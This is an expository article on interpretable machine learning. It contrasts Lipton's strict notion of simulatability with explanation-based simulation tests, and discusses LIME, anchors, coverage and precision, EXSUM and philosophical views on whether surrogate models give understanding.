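# Simulatability of models and simulation tests of explanations: how the two are related

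## Two meanings of simulatability

Simulatability has two meanings in interpretable machine learning, the study of how people can understand models learned from data. Both concern whether a person can work out what a model will output. Some researchers call a model simulatable if a person can carry out its whole computation by hand. Others use the term to mean that people correctly predict the model's outputs in a test after seeing an explanation of it. People can succeed in such a test even if nobody could run the model by hand.

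An invented example shows the difference. A bank decides on loans with a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions. The tree checks in turn whether the applicant's credit score is above 649, whether the applicant earns more than $30,000 a year, and whether the loan is smaller than $10,000. It refuses the loan at the first no and approves it if all three answers are yes. A loan officer with the tree on a card can work through it for any applicant in seconds and reach the model's decision every time. A second bank uses a neural network with millions of numerical parameters, which no officer could work through. When the network refuses one applicant, the bank's officer receives a one-line rule: if the credit score is 649 or lower, the network refuses. The next applicant has a score of 610, so the officer predicts a refusal, and the network refuses. The two officers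 do equally well on that applicant. But the first has run the model, while the second has applied a rule that happens to agree with the model there and gives no prediction for an applicant with a score of 720.

### Running the whole model

Model-level simulatability, the strict sense of the word, comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which examines what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Lipton argues that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The definition does not mention explanations, because the person works from the model itself.

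Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for the cases that matter. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than thirty years to work through a single prediction from a network that uses a billion multiplications.

A harder ambiguity is whether the whole model must be small or only the computation for a single prediction. Lipton notes that these may be two subtypes of simulatability. A decision tree with twenty levels, for example, can contain 1,048,575 questions, but a single prediction uses only twenty of them. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) turned Lipton's notion into a task in which people run a model on a given input, and counted the operations each run requires. In its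 example tree, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32, so the length of the computation depends on the input as well as the model.

The choice of subtype affects what a person learns. Someone who follows twenty questions down the large tree knows how it reached the decision to refuse this applicant, and could trace the decision for the next one. But that person doesn't know what the other million questions do, or whether they lead the tree to treat two groups of applicants differently. Lipton's informal description, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, fits only the subtype based on size.

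A model's type therefore doesn't guarantee that it is simulatable. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are known for being easy to understand, but one with ten thousand inputs would take a person at least several hours to work out by hand. Lipton concludes that very high-dimensional models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who use the strict sense today keep their models small enough to meet it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and they limit their decision trees to six levels, or at most 63 questions.

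Lipton distinguishes simulatability from two other kinds of transparency. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense on its own. For example, a node in a medical tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. A model can have one of these kinds of transparency and lack another. If a bank replaced the names of its inputs with meaningless codes, an officer could still run the three-question tree without knowing what the questions were about. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) kept these three notions but treated them as levels, so that a decomposable model becomes simulatable once it is self-contained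 enough for a human to reason about as a whole.

All three concern how the model works. Lipton puts post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a model after training, in a separate category concerned with what else we can learn from the model. This category includes verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, comparisons with similar cases, and local explanations, which describe a model's behaviour near one input. These methods are attractive because they apply to an opaque model, one too large or complex for a person to work through, without reducing its accuracy. Lipton admits that the border between the categories is not absolute, but asks for different evidence in each. Someone who claims that a model is transparent can show this directly, while someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should set a clear objective and demonstrate that the explanation achieves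 it.

### Predicting from an explanation

Correct prediction is one such objective, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied the tests for it. They objected that people claimed models were interpretable because they felt they knew interpretability when they saw it. They proposed measuring it, among other ways, with experiments in which people carry out simplified tasks, two of which are still used. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. If the network refuses an applicant who would have repaid, "refuse" is the correct answer. In counterfactual simulation, people receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give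 a different, desired output. For a refused applicant, they might name the credit score at which the model would approve the application.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these tasks to measure the quality of an explanation, whether it is "the model itself or a post-hoc interpretation of a black-box model". This is sensible because it puts very different explanations on one scale, but the same score can then reflect two different abilities. When people get the three-question tree as the explanation, forward simulation tests whether they can do what Lipton's definition requires. If the explanation is instead one line about a neural network, the task tests how well that line helps them predict the network's output on the particular inputs the experimenter chose.

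The paper describes the tasks without using the noun "simulatability". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) applied the term to them, stating that "A model is simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs" and presenting the two tasks as tests for that property. This definition doesn't specify how the person arrives at the prediction or how many of the possible inputs they must get right. The bank's tree satisfies it because an officer can run the tree on any applicant. The network arguably satisfies it too, for applicants with scores of 649 or lower, because an officer has the rule. The definition makes simulatability a property of the model in both cases, even though the officer has never seen the network.

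Hase and Bansal also changed the counterfactual task. They edited the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the model's output on the edited input, because asking people to invent an edit that changes the output requires creative answers, which are hard to collect in quantity. Most later work follows them, and counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting a model's output on an altered input after seeing its output on the original input and an explanation of that output.

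They valued the property because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs, but the test records only which output people expected. The second officer's rule would predict refusals just as well if the network ignored credit scores and reacted to missed payments, so long as everyone with a low score had missed some. There is still a fair case for the broad usage. Hase and Bansal say they judge interpretability by its usefulness, and anyone who has to anticipate a model's behaviour needs correct predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, likewise treat it as a core question of interpretability whether humans understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour on unseen cases. A problem arises only when someone takes a score for simulatability in the broad sense as evidence of transparency in the strict sense.

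Since then, the word has become more closely tied to explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define simulatability as an evaluation protocol for explanations that measures their usefulness by how well they help a user predict a model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same way. Both papers describe an explanation-level simulation test, whose result depends on the explanation, the inputs and the simulator. The simulator makes the predictions, and can be a person, a fixed procedure or, increasingly, a language model. The protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is typical. The simulator sees a passage, a question about it and the model's answer, and has to predict the model's answer to a different question about the same passage, once without the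 model's explanation and once with it. Any gain in accuracy with the explanation, called the uplift, is the explanation's contribution.

"Simulatable" can also describe an input rather than a model or an explanation, depending on whether the explanation helps predict the model's output for that input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls a new question "unsimulatable" if the explanation of an earlier answer does not entail any answer to it. Annotators disagreed about which questions fit this definition. For example, if a model had explained an earlier answer by comparing the lifespans of two animals, and the new question was whether turtles can outlive sharks, some annotators thought the explanation settled how the model would answer, while others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for either animal. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025)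 extends the usage to models that write longer texts, calling an input simulatable if the explanation lets an observer narrow down the outputs to expect.

### A simple model beside an opaque one

Many of the explanations in these tests are themselves small models. The position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argued for separating explanations from the model, so that engineers could keep whatever model worked best and still explain it. The best-known method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the opaque one near a single input.

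To explain why a classifier judged a film review positive, LIME first represents the review as a list of the words it contains, a form that a person can follow. It then creates thousands of variants with randomly chosen words removed and records the probability of "positive" that the classifier gives each one. It weights the variants by their closeness to the original, so a review missing one word counts for much more than a review missing most of its words. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between variant and original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Last, LIME fits a sparse linear model to the weighted results by selecting a handful of words, ten for instance, and finding the weight for each word that best reproduces the classifier's probabilities. These words and their weights are the explanation. LIME never uses the classifier's internal workings.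 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop when the forest had 1,000 trees.

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the opaque model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g imitates f under that weighting, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by its number of non-zero weights. Only g has to be simple, and f can be any size. Lipton blurs this point by crediting Ribeiro and colleagues with the strict notion of simulatability, based on their remark that an interpretable model can be "readily presented to the user with visual or textual artifacts". In the LIME paper, that remark describes g. A person can take ten words and ten weights and work through the whole sum, so the surrogate passes Lipton's test, but the classifier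 remains as opaque as before. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a surrogate that is faithful to the classifier near one input is not necessarily faithful to it across all inputs.

In 2018, the same three researchers proposed anchors, which are explanations in the form of if-then rules instead of weighted sums. When an input meets an anchor's conditions, the model almost always gives the same prediction, whatever the input's other features are. The second bank's rule is borrowed from a real anchor, in which a score of 649 or lower on FICO, an American credit rating, was enough for a prediction of "bad loan". That anchor explained a model made of 400 boosted trees, not a neural network.

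With either kind of explanation, a person makes a prediction by working through something small and simulatable, and the experimenter checks the prediction against a model that is neither small nor simulatable. If the predictions are accurate, what does that show about the model?

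## What a local surrogate makes predictable, and for which inputs

If people correctly predict a model's outputs using a surrogate, the surrogate agrees with the model on the inputs where they used it. Those could be most of the inputs the model will ever receive, or almost none. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a definition that includes both how well the surrogate agrees with the model and the share of inputs on which it does.

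### A region and a simple classifier

They define a local explanation of a model f at an input x as a pair (R, g). R, the covered region, is the set of inputs to which the explanation applies, including x, and g is a classifier on R, usually a simple one meant to approximate f there. For the second bank's rule, x is the refused applicant, R contains every applicant with a score of 649 or lower, and g outputs "refuse" for all of them.

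Two numbers describe such a pair. The local loss is the probability that g and f disagree on an input from the region, Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R]. The local mass is the probability that an input falls in the region, Pr[x′ ∈ R]. Both depend on where the inputs come from, such as the population of bank applicants. If a fifth of the applicants have scores of 649 or lower and the network refuses 97% of that fifth, the local mass is 0.20 and the local loss is 0.03. Researchers who work with rules usually call the local mass "coverage" and use "precision", which is one minus the local loss.

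Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider two extremes for the region R. If R contains only x, g only has to output f(x). The local loss is zero, but the explanation is worthless because it contains only an output the person has already seen. If R is the whole input space, g has to match f everywhere, and if it did, the bank could use g instead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat local mass as a property of an explanation and don't claim that any particular value is best. The first extreme also shows that a low local loss alone doesn't make an explanation good, since anyone can get a low loss by shrinking the region.

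For a whole set of explanations, they measure the share of inputs whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the user chooses. They prefer this share to the average loss because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. They also prove that outsiders need more data to check explanations when the regions are smaller.

Inside R, a person can predict the second bank's network by running g, even though the network itself isn't simulatable. This predictability is limited to R and to the network's outputs. If engineers retrained the network so that every parameter changed, but it still refused 97% of the applicants with low scores, the bank's officer would predict its decisions as well as before and wouldn't notice the change.

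LIME gives a person g but not R. Its weighting by closeness falls off gradually, so there is no edge at which the explanation stops applying. In their paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the danger with a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The network rated "This movie is not bad" positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight. That is right for this sentence, because removing "not" makes the review more negative. But someone who applied the same weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to push the network towards "positive" there too. A linear surrogate has one weight for "not", while the word's effect on the network depends on the word it negates. The anchor for the first sentence is the rule that the network almost always rates a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad". This rule avoids the error because it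 makes no prediction for the second sentence.

A user also couldn't work out LIME's region from the idea of a local surrogate, because researchers don't agree on what "local" means. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) applied six methods to one prediction by a neural network and plotted the inputs each method sampled. LIME samples around x. GSLS first finds the nearest input that the model classifies differently and samples around that. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs. The samples looked very different, so each surrogate imitated the network in a different region. In a separate example, LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input's features, gave conflicting explanations of one prediction by a random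 forest. Both might have been accurate about the inputs they sampled, but a user had no way to compare them.

Several researchers have tried to specify the region in which a local surrogate matches the model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* treats coverage as the radius of a sphere around x and lets the user examine a range of radii instead of a single fixed one. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, note that a surrogate such as LIME's can describe a model very well at x but fail to extrapolate to nearby inputs. Their method finds a box, defined by an interval for each feature, in which the surrogate's prediction is guaranteed to match the model's. A small box is a sign that the explanation may mislead. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) also looks for such boxes, but notes that a box contains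 infinitely many inputs, so a limited number of model queries can certify it only approximately.

### Rules that state their region

Anchors state the region from the start. An anchor for x is a list of conditions A that x meets, where the model gives the same output as it gave for x on at least a share τ of the other inputs that meet them:

E[1{f(z) = f(x)}] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z | A) and A(x) = 1.

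D is a distribution of variants of x, and D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to variants that meet the conditions. The left side of the inequality is the anchor's precision. The anchor's coverage is the share of variants from D that meet the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. They can't calculate the precision exactly, so they estimate it from samples and accept a rule if its precision reaches τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. Among acceptable rules, they look for the one with the largest coverage.

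The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input. It adds one condition at a time, keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step, and estimates their precision by querying the model. If no shorter rule works, the algorithm can always return the rule that matches x exactly, which is valid but useless. The search therefore moves from one of the extremes that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe towards the other, and each added condition can only reduce the coverage.

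How far the search has to go depends on the input. In the paper's example from data on American incomes, the model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a married blue-collar worker earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his details reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded attributes, including his country, race, age bracket and education, so it applied to very few other people. In a comparison in *ReasonX* (2026), anchors also became longer and covered fewer inputs as the required confidence rose.

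A precision of 0.95 is an average over the region, so it doesn't show where the errors are. If 5% of the bank's low-scoring applicants have large savings and the network approves all of them, the rule has a precision of 0.95 and is wrong about every one of them. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from D. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why an image classifier recognised a beagle by keeping parts of the dog and pasting other pictures over the rest of the image. They call this distribution quite unrealistic, and precision on such images is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

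They tested both kinds of explanation with simulated users, which are fixed procedures that apply an explanation mechanically. The three datasets covered incomes, rearrests of released prisoners and loans. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They then explained the models' predictions on one part of the data and applied each explanation to a separate test set. The anchor user predicted only when the anchor's conditions held. The naive LIME user applied the linear surrogate to every test input. Another LIME user predicted only when the surrogate's probability passed a threshold, which they tuned until the average precision equalled that of anchors. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

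| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
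| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors had a precision of 93.4% to 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for naive LIME. But the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test inputs and gave no prediction for the rest. Tuned LIME covered more than anchors in five of the nine cases and less in the other four. But real users could not have tuned it, because the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at the test answers, and the right threshold varied from 67% to 91%.

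Coverage can be a poor guide to how easily a person could simulate the model. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, so anyone with its weights could work out its prediction for every person in the income data, one attribute at a time. It comes close to passing Lipton's test, yet its average anchor covered only 10.7% of the inputs, compared with 9.7% for 400 boosted trees. Coverage was low mainly because each anchor is a single short rule, rather than because of any opacity in the model.

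### When every input needs an answer

The anchor user in this experiment could decline to predict. In many simulation tests people can't, and have to guess when the explanation doesn't apply. Their overall accuracy is then

A = c·p + (1 − c)·b,

where c is the coverage, p is the precision and b is the accuracy of their unaided guesses on uncovered inputs. As an illustration with invented numbers, take an anchor with a coverage of 0.10 and a precision of 0.95, and people who guess correctly 63% of the time on all kinds of input. Their accuracy with the anchor is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.662. The uplift is 3.2 percentage points, even though the explanation is right 95% of the time where it applies.

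If people guess as before outside the region, the uplift equals the coverage c times the difference between the precision p and their unaided accuracy inside the region. If the experimenter tested only covered inputs, the same anchor would produce an uplift of 32 points, ten times its uplift over all inputs. If people could already predict 90% of the covered inputs unaided, the uplift over all inputs would fall to half a point. A reported uplift is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage and the unaided accuracy on the covered inputs. Higher precision wouldn't help much, since a perfect anchor with a coverage of 0.10 would add only 3.7 points. To gain ten points at a precision of 0.95, the anchor would have to cover about 31% of the inputs.

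The formula assumes that people know which inputs the explanation covers. Suppose they also apply the rule to another 20% of inputs, where it is right only 45% of the time. Their accuracy becomes 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.626, slightly below the 0.63 they would have had with no explanation. People are more likely to make this mistake when they are given a weight without the region where it applies, as in the example of the word "not".

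Requiring an answer to every question can also reverse the ranking of the two methods. With the boosted trees for income, the naive LIME user answered every question and was right 81.0% of the time. If we treat the averages for anchors as describing one typical anchor, a person using it would need to be right, unaided, on about 79% of the inputs it does not cover to match that score. Anyone who guessed less accurately would score higher by applying LIME to every input. Anchors do better in the table largely because their users can tell when to decline, and a test with compulsory answers hides this advantage.

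### Adding up the pieces

A person could collect many anchors, each for a different region. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with the boosted trees for rearrest, where a randomly chosen anchor covers 4.8% of the test inputs on average. They chose anchors greedily, each time adding the one that covered the most inputs not yet covered. Ten anchors covered about half of the inputs. In the illustration above, raising coverage from 0.10 to 0.50 at the same precision would increase the uplift from 3.2 points to 16.

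Covering the other half takes at least as many anchors as the first half, and probably far more, because each anchor chosen greedily adds no more new inputs than the one before it. Inputs near the model's decision boundary may each need a rule as specific as the one for the blue-collar worker. Even if a collection of anchors covered every input, it would be simulatable only if it were small enough for a person to search through.

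The rules can also contradict each other. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that two anchors with different predictions might apply to the same input, but thought this unlikely because each anchor is precise and their selection procedure favours anchors with little overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) tested this by generating anchors for every input in the validation data, with four kinds of model on each dataset, and found conflicting anchors in every case. Random forests often had the lowest share of conflicting anchors and logistic regression the highest, and models that predicted better tended to have fewer conflicts. The results show that precision alone doesn't prevent conflicts, but they don't show that a careful selection of ten anchors would conflict, since the test used every anchor generated.

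When two anchors predict different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, so conflicts can occur only where some anchor makes an error. If two anchors each cover 10% of inputs with a precision of 0.95, errors and therefore conflicts affect at most 1% of all inputs. For a hundred anchors that each cover 5% at the same precision, the bound is 25%. A larger collection covers more inputs but can also produce more conflicts, and a person who encounters one doesn't know which rule to follow.

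People can also try to generalise from several explanations instead of collecting them. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how well this works for explanations that score each word in a sentence by its influence on the model's output. In one SHAP explanation for a sentiment classifier, "memorable" scored 0.48. A reader might conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" generally score at least that high. EXSUM turns such a conclusion into a rule that specifies which words it applies to and the range their scores should fall in.

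Three measures describe each rule. Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, and validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range it predicts. Sharpness measures how narrow that range is and equals one minus the probability that a randomly chosen word's score falls in it. Sharpness is needed because a rule that allowed every possible score would be perfectly valid. The rule about words like "memorable" had a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%, but a validity of only 3.1%. To raise the validity to about 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to extend the range down to −0.01, which reduced the sharpness to 28.6%. The rule then meant only that very positive words rarely have clearly negative scores. Another rule, that common words such as "the" and "of" have scores close to zero, was valid for only 64% of them.

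Reading more explanations didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who drew conclusions from one, ten or thirty explanations. After thirty, a reader who noted a separate range for every word had more than 500 rules, but these covered less than 60% of the words, and similar words often had very different ranges. The researchers then wrote nine rules themselves, using 300 sentences and software that tuned the ranges. These rules covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of them on new sentences, but their sharpness was only 26.2%. The ranges were so wide that about three-quarters of randomly chosen scores would have fallen inside them. A second set of eleven rules, for a model that detects paraphrases, reached a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1%. Each set took about three hours to write.

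EXSUM's rules predict the scores in explanations, not the model's outputs, so these figures aren't simulation accuracies. Someone who knew every score would still have to work out the output. But the figures are relevant to the hope that people can learn how a model behaves in general from a few local explanations. Here, specialists worked systematically for three hours and produced a small set of vague rules.

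### Does a surrogate give understanding?

So far, a surrogate has counted as good if it predicts the model's outputs, but whether it also helps people understand the model is disputed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it doesn't, and that people should use interpretable models in high-stakes settings instead. One of her arguments is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate disagrees with the model 10% of the time, someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

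This argument works against surrogates for the whole input space, but it doesn't rule out a perfect surrogate for part of it. If a network with a billion parameters refuses every applicant whose score is below 500, the rule "refuse" is exactly right in that region, although it is far from equivalent to the network. The 10% objection is stronger, because precision doesn't locate the errors, but how much this matters depends on how the rule is used. A bank can use a rule that is wrong in one case in ten to estimate how many refusals to expect next month, but a judge can't rely on such a rule to decide about a single defendant.

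Rudin also argues that a surrogate may use different features from the model even if the two always agree. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a name that suits simulation tests because they measure how well people predict a model's output.

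How far this objection applies depends on how researchers test the surrogate. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features named in an anchor fixed and sample the rest of the row. Suppose again that the second bank's network responds to missed payments instead of credit scores. The rule still works for real applicants, but the test combines low scores with other people's payment records. The network approves many of the resulting applicants, so the rule's precision falls. An anchor that passes this test is therefore some evidence that the model responds to the features in it, but it doesn't show how the model calculates with them.

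Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a different defence of surrogates, by the philosopher Fleisher. Fleisher accepts that a method like LIME distorts the model but compares the distortion to an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood in a scientific theory. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but the law still helps people understand why a gas expands when heated. Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates have the same virtues as such theories: they are simple, pick out the features that made a difference to a decision, and focus on one of the many patterns in the model. If that is right, a surrogate can provide real understanding without running the same algorithm as the model or agreeing with it everywhere.

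The comparison defeats the claim that any inaccuracy prevents understanding, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Sullivan gives an example of a bad one, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later removed. With the gas law, by contrast, physicists can check that what it leaves out barely matters by adding terms for the interactions between particles, which contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature.

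Sullivan proposes similar checks for surrogates. The strictest requires the surrogate and the model to give the same output for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this check. In tests that Sullivan cites, the best surrogate approached only 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. Another check is to remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that does exactly this for LIME or SHAP, but researchers have built classifiers whose most important feature both methods fail to reveal, which suggests that they wouldn't pass reliably. Either check can be weakened to require success only with a certain probability. Sullivan doubts that even a probability of 0.8 would be enough to identify what caused a decision, and concludes that both methods often fail as idealisations.

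Anchors, which Sullivan doesn't assess, come closer to passing the second check. Their precision measures how often the output stays the same when everything outside the rule varies, so an anchor with a precision of 0.95 passes a probabilistic version of the check on variants from D. If idealisations can provide understanding, a narrow, tested rule is a better candidate than a linear model with an unknown region. But that understanding covers only the inputs the rule applies to, and the average anchor in the experiment applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of inputs.

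Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, doubts that such pieces are enough. He argues that local methods give people isolated correlations with no obvious way to generalise them, whereas understanding a model requires some grasp of how its features jointly determine its outputs. He thinks a very simple surrogate for the whole model, such as a short decision tree, can provide that grasp. He also denies that surrogates are like the standard kinds of idealisation. Scientists hope to remove some idealisations as their methods improve, but removing all of a surrogate's simplifications would bring back the opaque model. Other idealisations keep only the true causes of a phenomenon, while many different surrogates can imitate a model equally well. Páez treats a surrogate as a tool, and he thinks people show that they understand a model by using it and correctly inferring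 what it would do if things were different.

EXSUM's results support his doubts about generalising from local explanations, but his alternative, a surrogate for the whole model, can be wrong on any input. Only one of his three main examples, a decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, was built to imitate another model. The other two are a set of rule lists for predicting strokes and a checklist for bail decisions that uses two features and performs as well as random forests that use 64. Their designers trained them on the data and compared their performance with that of opaque models. Similar performance doesn't show that a simple model imitates an opaque one, because two models that are each correct for 80% of people can disagree about as many as 40% of them.

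Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, take a position between Rudin's and Fleisher's. They agree that surrogates resemble scientific models and that experts can use them to make reliable predictions over a restricted domain. But they argue that a person must know where a surrogate is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain in order to trust it. They describe a trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, the size of its domain and its accuracy there, and complain that researchers rarely test or describe the domain. Someone who doesn't know these limits will at best not understand the surrogate and at worst be misled by it.

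This condition seems right, and it separates the two kinds of surrogate better than asking whether they are false. A LIME explanation without a region doesn't meet it. An anchor partly meets it, because its user knows where it applies and roughly how often it fails there, but knows nothing about the model outside that region. A physicist who finds that the pressure is too high for the ideal gas law can use the van der Waals equation, which accounts for interactions between particles. When an applicant has a score of 720, the bank's officer knows that the rule doesn't apply but has no other rule to use.

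## Mathematical results on what local explanations reveal

Correct predictions about applicants with low scores do not show how the second bank's network treats anyone else. Two invented models show this precisely. Both refuse everyone with a score of 649 or lower. One, the first bank's tree, decides the remaining applications by income and loan size. The other looks up each remaining decision in a table with a row for every combination of forty yes-or-no facts about an applicant. The table has about 1.1 trillion rows, and its decisions follow no pattern.

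Let R be the set of applicants with scores of 649 or lower, and let g predict a refusal for all of them. This explanation has a local loss of zero for both models. A person's predictions inside R get the same score against either model, because the two models give the same outputs there. But a person can grasp only one of the two models in full. So no score computed inside R can show whether a model is simulatable.

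The second model arguably passes the looser version of Lipton's test, which requires only a short computation per prediction, because a person could quickly find a single row of a sorted table. But the argument works just as well if a network that needs a billion multiplications replaces the table.

Enlarging R doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a network makes the same decision as the tree for every possible applicant. Anyone with the tree could predict the network's decisions perfectly but still couldn't run the network by hand. Simulatability concerns the computation that produces the decisions, which the prediction score doesn't measure.

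Such a lucky case requires outputs with a short description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. The proof uses algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. Local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate over their range.

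The argument with two models assumes that the explanation depends only on how the model behaves inside R. LIME and SHAP also use inputs outside R, so they might give the two models different explanations, and a careful reader might learn something about the table from the difference. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a reader can learn this way.

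### What an explanation rules out

They start with someone who knows that a model f belongs to some set of functions F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. This person sees the model's output for one input, x₀, and then an explanation of that output. Each step rules out some candidates:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀ as f}

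For explanations that aren't unique, such as anchors, F_explain contains the functions for which the given explanation is valid. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function that is consistent with the output. An explanation that only repeats f(x₀) is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial.

Ruling out a few functions may still leave the model free to do almost anything elsewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure from learning theory. Draw n inputs at random and give each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then choose the function in the set that matches these meaningless labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

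Rad(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are the labels. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, while a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if Rad(F_explain) is strictly smaller than Rad(F_predict).

For decision trees, the gradient at x₀, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, is a non-trivial explanation but not an informative one. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at x₀ rules out trees with a cut running exactly through x₀. But a very slight shift of such a cut can leave the tree's output unchanged on all n inputs, so the remaining trees fit random labels as well as before.

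For linear functions, by contrast, the output at x₀ and the gradient determine the function everywhere. F_explain therefore contains only f, so no explanation could be more informative than the gradient.

This changes when the functions are only nearly linear. Günther and colleagues consider differentiable functions that stay within a distance ε of some linear function. However small ε is, such a function can have tiny, steep ripples, and the gradient at x₀ may describe a ripple instead of the overall slope, so gradients are not informative. They are also not informative on the set of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, or on the set of all polynomials with values in that range.

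The proof for differentiable functions resembles the argument with two models. Take any n random inputs and labels, and any function g that agrees with f at x₀. Almost certainly, none of the n inputs is exactly x₀, so some ball around x₀ contains none of them. Inside a smaller ball, replace g with f, and join the two smoothly in the space between. The new function has f's gradient at x₀ but g's outputs on all n inputs. So for every function that fits the labels well before the explanation is given, another fits them equally well and is consistent with the explanation.

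### SHAP and anchors on decision trees

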